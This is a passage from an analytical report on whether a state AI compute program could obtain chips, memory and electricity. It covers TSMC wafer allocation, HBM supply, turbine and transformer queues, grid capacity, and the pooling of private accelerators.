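It is also unclear how many wafers a state order would take from phone makers. TSMC already puts AI customers first, so a private AI company is ready to take any wafers a phone maker gives up, and that company loses out if the state gets them instead. A state order would take wafers from phones only if it led TSMC to cut phone makers' supply further than planned. TSMC has reasons not to do that, since Apple and Nvidia still have the two largest claims on its advanced capacity, according to Chen. The compute that seems available from phones may therefore have been going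 to private AI companies anyway.

Which AI companies would lose supply depends on what the state buys. Rubin GPUs use Nvidia's allocation of TSMC wafers. If TSMC does not enlarge that allocation, the state's million GPUs would otherwise have gone to Nvidia's other customers, such as Microsoft, Meta and the smaller cloud companies. Google and Amazon would still have the chips they design for themselves. If TSMC gives Nvidia more wafers, Google, Amazon and AMD would lose supply too. According to Chen, Amazon's chip division has recently been getting more 3-nanometer capacity, which it could lose.

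A state program could try to avoid this by going to another manufacturer, but Samsung's lines are full as well. Samsung expects demand for its processes at 8 nanometers and below to exceed capacity next year, with utilization above 100%, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, starts mass production in 2027 with chips for Tesla.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

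Thousands of vertical wires carry data through each DRAM chip in an HBM stack. The wires and their circuits take up area that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one faulty chip among eight or twelve can spoil the whole stack.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, also puts the ratio above three and says it rises with each generation, according to a June research note from S&P Global (2026). Samsung expects the next two generations to have larger chips and more wiring steps, which would limit output further.

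By these estimates, HBM is only about 9% of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026, but it takes more than a fifth of the wafers because each bit needs three times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM. Micron told investors that manufacturers are also moving cleanroom space from NAND, the flash memory used for storage, to DRAM, according to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

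AI companies buy nearly all HBM, but memory makers can produce more of it by making less ordinary DRAM. HBM supply is therefore more flexible than total DRAM supply, though expanding it leaves less memory for phones, PCs and servers. How far memory makers shift production depends on profit. HBM used to earn much more than ordinary DRAM, which gave them a reason to switch. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its margins were close to or above those on HBM contracts, and Chiam and colleagues concluded that customers would have to pay more to get additional HBM. A state program would have to outbid phone and server makers as well as AI companies.

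### The example order in memory

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. This implies total HBM demand of about 35,000 million gigabits. They also say that Rubin has 50% more HBM than Blackwell. Since Blackwell has 192 gigabytes, Rubin would have 288, or 2,304 gigabits. A million Rubin GPUs would need about 2,300 million gigabits, or between 6% and 7% of 2026 HBM demand.

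The 80% figure overstates how easily phone memory could be converted into HBM, because it assumes that one bit of phone memory yields one bit of HBM. If each bit of HBM takes the place of three or four bits of phone memory, the memory from a 25% fall in consumer shipments would make only about 20–26% of the year's HBM.

The example order also needs ordinary memory. Nvidia's standard Rubin rack has one Vera processor for every two GPUs, and each Vera comes with 1,536 gigabytes of DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. A million GPUs would therefore need about 6,100 million gigabits of this memory.

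| What a million Rubin GPUs need | Amount | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N3 wafers | about 156,000 | 36% of phone makers' 2026 N3 wafers |
| HBM | about 2,300 million gigabits | 6–7% of 2026 HBM demand |
| Ordinary DRAM for the Vera processors | about 6,100 million gigabits | 1.6% of 2026 DRAM demand |
| All memory, with HBM counted as the ordinary DRAM it replaces | 13,100–15,400 million gigabits | the memory in 12–14% of a year's consumer devices |

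The last row scales Chiam and colleagues' numbers for phones, PCs and other devices, using ratios of three and four to one. If memory makers took the whole order out of consumer memory, the effect would be about as large as the 10–15% fall in device shipments that Chiam and colleagues already expected for 2026, and would add to it. Samsung says demand from AI servers has already kept mobile memory short since late 2025. Its phone business lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).

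These numbers depend on the accelerator's design. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to have about four times as much HBM, so a program that waited for it would need around a quarter of 2026's HBM for the same number of GPUs. Press reports say that Nvidia has replaced some of Rubin's twelve-layer stacks with eight-layer ones. A GPU with only eight-layer stacks of the same memory chips would carry a third less HBM, and the example order would fall to about 4% of 2026 HBM demand.

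### The memory makers' order books

On October 28, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. The company has signed long-term agreements of up to five years with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and these cover more than half of its capacity in both 2027 and 2028 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). According to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), the agreements set a price range and require safeguards such as deposits, and customers are asking for more than twice what SK hynix can supply.

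| | HBM for 2027 | Long-term agreements | Expected length of the shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix | sold out, like its DRAM, through 2029 | 14 customers, more than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | until 2030 |
| Samsung | sold out | 10 customers and talks with 10 more; target of 60–70% of capacity by 2030 | through 2028 |
| Micron | agreements for most of it | $32 billion in customer commitments, mostly cash deposits | at least through its 2028 financial year |

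The Micron figures come from The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026). Customers' total commitments rose by almost half in three months, from $22 billion in June.

All three companies benefit when investors believe in a long shortage, and Samsung's shares fell on the day it gave a shorter estimate than SK hynix. Requests for twice the available supply overstate demand if customers ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it, or ask all three suppliers for the same chips. The cash deposits and rising prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by nearly 30% in each of the last two quarters, or more than 60% in half a year, partly because it sold more of the expensive HBM4. Yet SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, roughly the same as in 2026.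 If higher prices could quickly increase the memory supply, that growth rate should have risen.

SK hynix describes its supply as "effectively sold out" by counting both signed agreements and those still being negotiated. A government could therefore get HBM for 2028 or 2029 by signing before the customers still in talks, who would then lose supply. SK hynix says it checks buyers' finances before it plans capacity around their demand, and a well-funded government should pass that check easily. Korean media reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among those seeking server memory agreements with SK hynix and Samsung. If a state order displaced them, an American official might count that as a success, though it would not add to the world's compute.

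HBM for 2027 is harder to get. Samsung has finished negotiating prices for all of its 2027 supply and is still receiving requests for more. SK hynix has also settled next year's quantities and prices with its main customers. A state program that wanted the example order in 2027 would have to persuade Nvidia to give it accelerators that Nvidia had already planned to build with that memory for other customers.

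These order books are also evidence about whether N3 is still the tightest limit. In September, Bhatia said that memory is "the chief constraint in AI," ahead of logic and power, though he works for a company that sells memory. Customers' requests are better evidence. SK hynix says some customers want HBM stacks with fewer layers so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. They would have little reason to want this if they had no spare processors to pair with the memory. By the end of 2026, HBM was probably at least as scarce as N3 wafers.

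### When new plants open

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer. The table gives dates for the N3 and memory projects.

| Start of production | Plant | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full output by the end of 2026 | SK hynix, M15X | DRAM for HBM4 |
| 2027 | SK hynix, first Yongin fab | DRAM |
| First half of 2027 | TSMC, new fab in Tainan | N3 |
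| First wafers in mid-2027 | Micron, new plants | memory |
| Third quarter of 2027 | TSMC, second Arizona fab | N3 |
| First half of 2028 | TSMC, additional Tainan fab | N3 |
| 2028 | TSMC, second fab in Japan | N3 |

The Arizona and Japan dates come from 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, and Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports the additional fab in Tainan. TSMC has also discussed working with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project. Musk hopes for volume production in the second half of 2028 but says the schedule is very uncertain.

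The companies are building these plants anyway, so a state order for wafers from the new Tainan fab in 2027 takes them from customers who were counting on that fab.

Until the new fabs open, TSMC is getting more N3 wafers out of its existing buildings by converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometer work and shifting capacity between older and newer processes. This also takes capacity from AI chips, because Blackwell is made on a 5-nanometer-family process and, Chiam and colleagues estimate, still ships in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026. Some of the extra Rubin GPUs therefore replace Blackwells.

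A longer-lasting increase requires new cleanrooms. Each one needs constantly filtered air, floors that hardly vibrate, and its own supplies of very pure water and gases. Engineers then need months to get the machines working together and reduce the number of defective chips. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months later. That is slightly ahead of its earlier schedule.

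Higher spending does not shorten these steps much. Samsung will sharply raise its chip investment in 2027, but a vice president in its memory business said the increase could hardly add to output in 2028 because of the time between starting a fab and producing wafers, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. Micron is also raising its spending, mostly on construction, and expects this to add cleanroom space in late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Its new plants will produce their first wafers in mid-2027 but will need several more quarters to affect the market much. The company lists long construction times, too few skilled workers, permits and energy supply among the obstacles.

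Chipmaking machines are another constraint. Tom's Hardware quotes TSMC executive Cliff Hou as saying that by July the company's expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate. A state that paid for another fab would join the same queue for machines, and some companies already waiting would get theirs later.

TSMC's additional Tainan fab is the best evidence that new demand can produce new supply fairly soon. TSMC announced the fab in October 2026, citing strong customer demand, and expects production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Building in a science park where it already has fabs probably helps. If a large multiyear state order led TSMC to add another fab on the same timetable, the extra wafers would arrive during 2028. But the memory makers' latest spending increases will add cleanroom space only at the end of 2028 or later. Until then, more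 N3 wafers would mean more accelerators only if memory makers also moved DRAM capacity to HBM or chip designers put less memory beside each processor.

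## Electricity: turbines, grid connections and existing power plants

A state program that got its million GPUs would still have to power them. The electricity could come from a new power plant, a new connection to existing plants, or grid capacity that sits idle except during a few peak hours a year. How much a state order takes from other users depends heavily on which source it uses.

### The example order in gigawatts

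The 1.4 gigawatts given earlier for a million accelerators was for H100s. A million Rubin GPUs would need at least twice as much. Industry reports put the power limit of each Rubin GPU at about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting the operator chooses. They put a full rack of 72 GPUs, including its CPUs and networking equipment, at about 190 or 230 kilowatts.

| | Chip alone | With its share of the rack | With 10% for cooling | One million |
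| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1.3 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.4 GW |
| Rubin, lower setting | 1.8 kW | 2.6 kW | 2.9 kW | 2.9 GW |
| Rubin, higher setting | 2.3 kW | 3.2 kW | 3.5 kW | 3.5 GW |

The calculations below use 3 gigawatts, less than half of the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho estimate for a full national project.

Only part of this would be extra demand. In the earlier example, where factories were already at full capacity, the state took 700,000 accelerators from American buyers and 300,000 from foreign ones. The American buyers would have needed about 2.1 gigawatts to run their accelerators, so national demand rises by only 0.9 gigawatts. But those 2.1 gigawatts are at the companies' sites, so the country still has to supply a new 3-gigawatt site unless the state rents the space the companies can no longer fill.

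### The queue for gas turbines

IFP, a Washington policy institute, argues in the last part of its *Compute in America* series that natural gas must supply much of the near-term power for AI because advanced nuclear and geothermal plants will take longer to build at scale. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power dominate the market for large gas turbines.

GE Vernova's turbine queue nearly doubled in a year, from 62 gigawatts under contract in the autumn of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, and the company forecast at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). These totals combine firm orders with slot reservations, for which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule. In June 2026, the queue consisted of 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 of reservations.

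GE Vernova has just raised its output to a rate of 20 gigawatts a year. In its July earnings call, the company said it planned to reach 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (GE Vernova 2026). Building 130 gigawatts would take six and a half years at the present rate, or about five with the planned growth.

On December 3, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was selling slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032, according to a machine-written MarketBeat report (2026). He expects at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, a figure that Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026) also gives. The company would then be effectively sold out through 2032.

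A large turbine can need another 18 months after delivery before it produces power. Strazik told investors in July that machines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would start up in 2032 and 2033. A government that ordered one today could expect electricity in about 2033, when any Rubin GPUs it had bought to go with the turbine would be six years old.

New contracts cost 10–20% more than at the end of 2025 on a like-for-like basis. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, says the company's average price per kilowatt for 2026 should be nearly 50% above 2025. Part of the gap arises because GE Vernova has been selling more small turbines and more of the equipment that surrounds a large one, both of which raise the price per kilowatt.

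The other two manufacturers are also busy. Jaffe (2026) compared the companies' order books in August:

| | Gigawatts on order, mid-2026 | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 116 | firm orders and slot reservations |
| Siemens Energy | 69 | backlog, after 15 GW of bookings in one quarter |
| Mitsubishi | 35 | large turbines only |

The table doesn't prove that GE Vernova has the longest wait, because the companies may count reservations differently. Siemens Energy's total backlog, which includes grid equipment and wind turbines, has reached €164 billion, or nearly four years of revenue (dpa, *4,1 Milliarden Euro*, 2026). GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog equals a little over four years of its revenue. Siemens Energy's gas orders rose 45.9% in the financial year that ended in September, and the company says it will keep expanding capacity (*Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro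 net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, 2026). Ansaldo Energia, a smaller Italian manufacturer, has returned to the American market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026).

### How far turbine makers respond

Utility Dive (2025) reported that in October 2025 Strazik did not yet see a justification for going beyond 20 gigawatts a year. Nine months later he was planning for 30. Customers' down payments are financing the expansion, which will fit inside the existing factories. The company has already secured much of the supply of parts. Strazik also told the December conference that 30 gigawatts was not a ceiling.

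This supply response allows a rough estimate of the elasticity. If the 10–20% price rise since late 2025 alone explained the 50% increase in planned output, the supply elasticity would be between 2.5 and 5. That is too high, because turbine prices had already been climbing and the lengthening queue must have influenced the decision as much as the price did. But even a supply elasticity of 1, combined with a demand elasticity of 0.5, gives an added share of two-thirds. For orders that can wait until the 2030s, most of a state purchase could plausibly be new output.

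Strazik told analysts in July that supply and demand for large turbines looked balanced over the next five to six years, and in December that he needed no further capital spending to meet current demand. Turbine makers do not want to be left with idle factories if the boom ends, so a state order would persuade them to expand further only if it looked likely to lead to more orders, or if the government paid for the extra capacity.

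### What a state order does to a queue this long

If the state orders 3 gigawatts of turbines from GE Vernova and joins the back of the line, the buyers ahead of it lose nothing. The buyers behind it wait about five weeks longer, because 3 gigawatts is a tenth of the output the company plans for 2030. They wait less if the company adds capacity in response.

A state that wants turbines in 2028 has to take another buyer's place in the queue, and 3 gigawatts would be an eighth of that year's planned production. It could buy a reservation from a customer whose project has stalled, or use the Defense Production Act to put its contract first. The Act is more practical here than with TSMC's wafers because GE Vernova builds its large turbines in Greenville, South Carolina. Either way, if output for 2028 doesn't change, each turbine the state receives is one fewer for other buyers. Buying a reservation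 from a project that would have failed anyway does less harm to customers in the queue, but the slot would otherwise have gone to the next one.

Many of those customers are outside AI. GE Vernova says traditional customers, mostly utilities, account for about 80% of its contracted gigawatts and data centers for 20%. If the state displaced customers in proportion to these shares, about 2.4 of its 3 gigawatts would come from traditional customers. World compute could then grow by taking electricity from other uses, much as it can grow by taking wafers from phones when TSMC shifts production to AI. The true data center share must be higher than 20%, though, because Reuters attributes utilities' purchases partly to demand from the data centers they serve. A utility that loses its slot may also keep an old coal plant running for longer, which maintains the electricity supply but adds pollution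 and raises fuel bills.

Smaller turbines can shorten the wait. Aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines, can start producing power about six months after they ship. GE Vernova sold 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, many to customers who want them to supply power until a large turbine arrives. They cost more to run because they use fuel less efficiently than large turbines. Strazik said it is hard to tell how much small equipment the market will be able to supply in five or six years, so its supply could respond more strongly than that of large turbines.

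A turbine reservation also doesn't guarantee a power plant. GE Vernova turns a reservation into an order only when the customer has a firm schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Strazik mentioned growing interest in hiring contractors from Southeast Asia to build gas plants elsewhere, which suggests that experienced crews are scarce too. A state program would compete with the other turbine buyers for those crews.

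### Transformers and grid connections

Transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from the plant to the data center. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, found in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. With those waits, a transformer ordered this month would arrive in the middle or second half of 2029.

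Grid equipment factories are expanding. GE Vernova bought full control of the transformer maker Prolec in February and expects its investments there to raise output significantly in 2028. In the first half of the year it also booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill. This lets an American program draw on more suppliers, but makes utilities abroad wait. Output of switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, can grow faster. GE Vernova planned to ship about 10,500 units of one common type this year, up from 9,000, by adding shifts and automation to existing factories. The company's grid equipment prices are rising by a high single-digit percentage this year, less than turbine prices.

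Power lines take much longer. According to IFP, a new transmission line takes ten years to build on average, and some take more than twenty. Annual construction fell from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500. Money does little to speed up construction, because much of the delay comes from permits, local opposition and disputes over who pays.

New power plants also wait for permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted roughly 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage in American queues at the end of 2024. The typical project that began operating commercially in 2023 had requested its connection nearly five years earlier. Data centers also have to wait for connections. By late 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests from large customers for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever served.

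Most of those Texas projects will never be built, because a developer can file in several places and build in only one. A government with a funded project could therefore move up the queue as weaker projects drop out, without displacing anyone who would have built. But where the local grid has room for only one large customer, connecting the state's project keeps a private data center from connecting. Some regions have no room at all. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that parts of the American grid are reaching their limits and that some places have halted new data centers.

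A site with its own gas plant can avoid waiting for a grid connection. But it needs more turbine capacity than its load, because large turbines have to stop for major maintenance about every four years and some others will fail. A self-sufficient 3-gigawatt site might need 4 gigawatts of turbines, which makes the wait for turbines a bigger obstacle.

### What higher demand did to capacity prices

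The best place to see data centers competing with other customers is PJM, the organization that runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price, in dollars per megawatt per day, rose more than tenfold in three auctions:

| Delivery year (from June) | Capacity price per megawatt-day |
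| --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 (price cap) |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 (price cap) |

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated that the last three auctions would have cost $23.1 billion less, out of a total of $47.2 billion, without existing and expected data centers. Much of that difference comes from data centers that PJM expects but that may not open on time, so customers are paying for some demand that may never arrive. Over the same period, PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which raised prices too.

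These prices would barely affect a state program's budget. At $333 per megawatt-day, capacity for 3 gigawatts costs about $365 million a year, under 1% of the $45 billion assumed for the GPUs. Similarly, IFP finds that a year of electricity costs about 5% as much as an H100 data center's yearly capital cost. Even if power prices doubled, the total would rise by less than 5%, and very few AI companies would cancel a project over that. When data centers, public or private, bid for scarce power, the higher prices mainly affect households and factories. An increase of $10 per megawatt-day would cost PJM's customers about $490 million a year, more than the state would pay for its own capacity.

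With the price at the cap, another 3 gigawatts of demand cannot raise it, so suppliers get no added incentive to build. The auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability target. An extra 3 gigawatts would have widened the gap by almost half and raised the risk of blackouts for everyone on the grid. This resembles TSMC's rationing of wafers, except that PJM must serve its existing customers, so the shortage leads to lower reliability or a refusal to connect new customers.

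### Unused capacity in the existing grid

Grid operators build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of it sits idle the rest of the year. A data center that can cut its demand in those few hours can use the spare capacity without any new power plant.

The leading estimate of how much room this leaves comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 of the largest American grid areas, which together account for about 95% of national peak demand. They then added a constant new load to each area and increased it until the new customers would have to give up a set share of their yearly electricity to keep total demand from exceeding the historical seasonal peak.

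| Share of yearly use given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

The average reduction in the first row lasts 1.7 hours. For a 3-gigawatt site, 0.25% of the year equals about 22 hours of full shutdown, spread over 85 hours of mostly partial cuts. The cost of AI hardware doesn't justify requiring data centers to run around the clock on new power plants that never stop, as IFP argues it does. IFP's own figure for an H100 is $11,250 of capital cost a year, and 0.25% of that is $28. Across a million GPUs, the lost time would be worth $28 million a year, or a few times that at Rubin's price. Waiting a month for a new plant would waste far more. On-site batteries or backup generators could keep the GPUs running through many of the short cuts.

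The 76 gigawatts are an upper limit. The study assumes that electricity can reach any point in a grid area and doesn't model the transmission lines. Ten 300-megawatt sites would be easier to supply than a single 3-gigawatt campus, which concentrates its demand at one point, but splitting up the cluster makes one very large training run harder. Running old plants for more hours also wears them out and leaves less time for maintenance.

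Private companies want the same spare capacity. The study found about 18 gigawatts of it in PJM if new customers give up 0.5% of their use, while PJM forecast in early 2025 that data centers would add about 30 gigawatts to its peak by 2030. If that forecast is right, a state program there would take capacity that private data centers would have used. In regions where demand is growing more slowly, it could use capacity that would otherwise go unused.

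### What a government can do that a private buyer cannot

Faster permits can add to the electricity supply, since a plant or power line that opens two years early provides two more years of electricity. IFP proposed exempting some federally financed AI power projects from full environmental review and using the Defense Production Act to speed up permits. Faster permits help most with power lines and new grid connections. They don't help a gas plant open sooner if its turbine won't arrive until 2031.

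Federal land provides a site with less local control, but it provides no electricity unless a power plant or strong grid connection is nearby. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own properties for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. IFP also suggests old coal sites, which already have grid connections. Reusing a connection after the coal plant closes adds usable grid capacity, because the connection would otherwise sit unused until another developer claimed it.

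The federal government also owns power producers. The Tennessee Valley Authority runs its own plants and sells to customers in seven states, and the Bonneville Power Administration sells electricity from federal dams in the Northwest. Ordering them to supply a state program from existing plants would divert power from local utilities, which would have to buy replacements or do without. Federal law gives public utilities first claim on much of the power from the dams. The Authority could build new plants for the program, but it would need turbines from the same manufacturers.

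The Energy Department can use emergency orders to keep old plants open. In May 2025 it ordered two plants in Michigan and Pennsylvania, with about 2 gigawatts of capacity in total, to keep running just before they were due to close, and it has since renewed the orders. Each order lasts at most 90 days, which makes it a weak basis for powering a data center for years. IFP counted 74 coal plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, due to retire by the end of 2029. Keeping them open would add power compared with letting them close, but it would also add a great deal of pollution. With capacity prices at their cap, some owners would probably delay closing anyway, and ordering those plants to stay open would add no power.

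A government could also offer to have its own program go offline before other customers when the grid is short of power. A private company can make the same offer, and for the reasons above it should do little harm to either. But a company under pressure to serve paying users around the clock may refuse, while officials running long training jobs could accept it as a condition of connecting early.

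Companies that can't get enough electricity in the United States can build abroad. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warns that permits and regulation limit how much electricity the United States can supply to AI, while other countries have energy ready. She describes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If a state program took a scarce American grid connection and a private company moved its accelerators to the Gulf as a result, world compute would stay the same, but a public data center would have replaced a private one in the United States.

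### Is power easier to expand than chips?

Large gas turbines take longer to get than some advocates of a state program assume. These advocates treat electricity as the easy part because the United States has plenty of gas and knows how to build power plants. The table assumes a turbine order in December 2026.

| What the state orders | When it could add supply |
| --- | --- |
| An extra N3 fab, on the timetable of TSMC's latest Tainan plant | during 2028 |
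| More memory cleanroom | end of 2028 or later |
| Large transformers | second half of 2029 for the longest waits |
| Large gas turbines from GE Vernova | about 2033 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | about six months after delivery, if a slot is free |
| A flexible connection to the existing grid | as soon as the local grid can carry the load |
| An emergency order for a plant about to close | at once |

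Chips still look harder to get than electricity overall, because nothing can replace N3 wafers or HBM in a Rubin GPU, while a data center can run on a small turbine, an old coal plant, a battery or the existing grid during hours when it has spare capacity. A program that needs 3 gigawatts in 2028 can probably assemble them from these sources, at a high price and with more pollution than planners would want. It is much less likely to find a million additional accelerators that year.

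The advantage shrinks as the program grows. Ten orders of this size would need 30 gigawatts, equal to the capacity of all the turbines GE Vernova plans to build in 2030 and about 40% of the room for new demand that Norris and colleagues found in the national grid. Private companies would compete for both. At that scale the program would need new large power plants, which would be ready later than the chips.

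## Pooling compute that private companies already own or have ordered

A government could avoid the waits for wafers, memory and turbines by using accelerators that companies already run or expect to receive. It might merge the leading AI companies, as Aschenbrenner predicts, requisition their data centers, or rent the accelerators for a few months. This could make the largest project several times bigger without any extra manufacturing. Pooling accounts for most of the gain in Berg and Ho's estimate of a national project.

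### Two routes to the same estimate

Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (the additions and multiplications that chips perform) by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

One way they get there starts with money. The government spends $244 billion, Apollo's peak share of the economy, in each of three years, and 80% of it goes to hardware. A dollar of H100s buys 22 billion operations per second, and each later year's hardware offers 30% more per dollar, so three years of spending buy as much speed as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at first-year performance. The chips calculate twice as fast when they use shorter, 8-bit numbers. Berg and Ho then assume that training achieves 40% of the chips' top speed and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

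0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 22 billion × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

That much hardware equals about 17 million H100s.

The other route starts with Nvidia's data center revenue in 2023 and 2024. Berg and Ho multiplied it by the American share of the world's AI compute and depreciated the hardware evenly over four years, which left $99 billion of useful hardware in the United States in mid-2025. They then extended the revenue trend, held the American share constant, and projected about $230 billion a year in further purchases. The total is about 27 million H100-equivalents, meaning accelerators of any type with the combined speed of 27 million H100s. The real pool would be larger, because the count leaves out Google's TPUs, which were about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

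Berg and Ho say that 100 days on this pool would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. That is too high if training runs at 40% of top speed, as in the budget route. An H100's top speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 27 million of them running at 40% would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65% of top speed, which is optimistic for a run of unprecedented size. The lower number is still close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

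### Where the gain comes from

Private companies were already going to spend the $230 billion in the trend, so the state's $244 billion budget either replaces their purchases or competes with them. If it replaces them, the state ends up owning the accelerators that the companies would have bought. Berg and Ho take the match between the two figures as a sign that the hardware will be available to buy.

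If the state competes with private buyers for chips, prices rise, and the estimate leaves out this increase. In the extreme case where output and budgets are fixed, adding the state's $195 billion a year for hardware to $230 billion of private money raises prices by 85%. The state then gets the equivalent of about 9 million H100s instead of 17 million, and its largest run shrinks to about 0.64 × 10²⁹. This overstates the loss because it treats the United States as a separate market, when foreign buyers would also give up some supply.

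According to Berg and Ho, pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, which implies that the company with the most compute holds a fifth to a quarter of the American total. Training compute grows about fourfold a year on the trend they use, so pooling equals about a year of that growth.

Their full project runs about two years ahead of the trend, which is a factor of 16 at fourfold annual growth. Pooling accounts for a factor of 4 or 5. The remaining factor of 3 or 4 seems to come from giving one run a much larger share of the pool, because a company normally divides its compute among its biggest run, smaller experiments and paying customers. Both steps use only accelerators that the industry was already going to buy.

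Even with 27 million H100-equivalents on the first day, a state program would still have to work up to the planned run, which is about 500 times the size of the largest as of July 2025, xAI's Grok 3. Developers usually prepare for a bigger run with scaling experiments and trial runs that have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho suspect this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

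### How much electricity the pool needs

Berg and Ho put the pool's power demand at 7.4 gigawatts. They start from the 1.4 gigawatts per million H100s used earlier, assume that each year's chips are 40% more energy-efficient than the previous year's, and multiply by 0.4 for utilization. Without the utilization adjustment, the figure is about 18.5 gigawatts.

The step is hard to justify. A chip running at 40% of its top calculating speed draws more than 40% of its maximum power, because it loses much of that speed while fetching data from memory and waiting for other chips, and moving data also takes electricity. Network switches and fans run throughout. If 0.4 instead meant that the machines stood idle 60% of the time, the electricity bill would fall, but the power supply would still have to cover the peak, because all the chips in a single run work at once. If servers averaged 75% of their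 maximum draw, the pool would need about 14 gigawatts.

The project looks easier to power if the government pools existing accelerators than if it adds new ones. Berg and Ho rely on 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which would cover a demand of 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. They acknowledge that developers had already intended much of that capacity for data centers. A government that pools existing accelerators can take over that electricity along with the chips, but one that adds accelerators can't count the capacity meant for data centers, because the companies' own chips would need it.

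Berg and Ho also suggest expanding a private site in either Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, using power requisitioned from nearby plants. To reach 7.4 gigawatts, the government would have to take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. To reach 18.5 gigawatts, it would have to take roughly 10% or 29%.

Leaving the accelerators where they are avoids most of this, because companies' existing data centers already have power connections. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for supplying power. But training is more difficult across distant sites, because the chips have to exchange results over long-distance links.

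### What one project could do with the pool

The simplest argument for pooling is that it allows a larger training run. This matters most to people who expect the size of the biggest run to decide who reaches AGI first. Pooling also works in an emergency that would prevent the government from buying new chips. Berg and Ho note that a national project might come during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could not supply the hardware. The accelerators already in American data centers would then be nearly all that the government could get.

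One project would also repeat less work. Suppose five companies of equal size each spend 40% of their compute on experiments, and half of those experiments only repeat what a rival has already tried. Merging the companies would free 20% of their combined compute, as much as one of them owns. These percentages are invented, and companies keep too much secret for outsiders to measure the real overlap. Avoiding repeated work is the one way pooling could increase useful compute without new chips. The gain would be smaller if the repeated experiments catch mistakes, or if rivals pursue different methods because nobody knows which will succeed.

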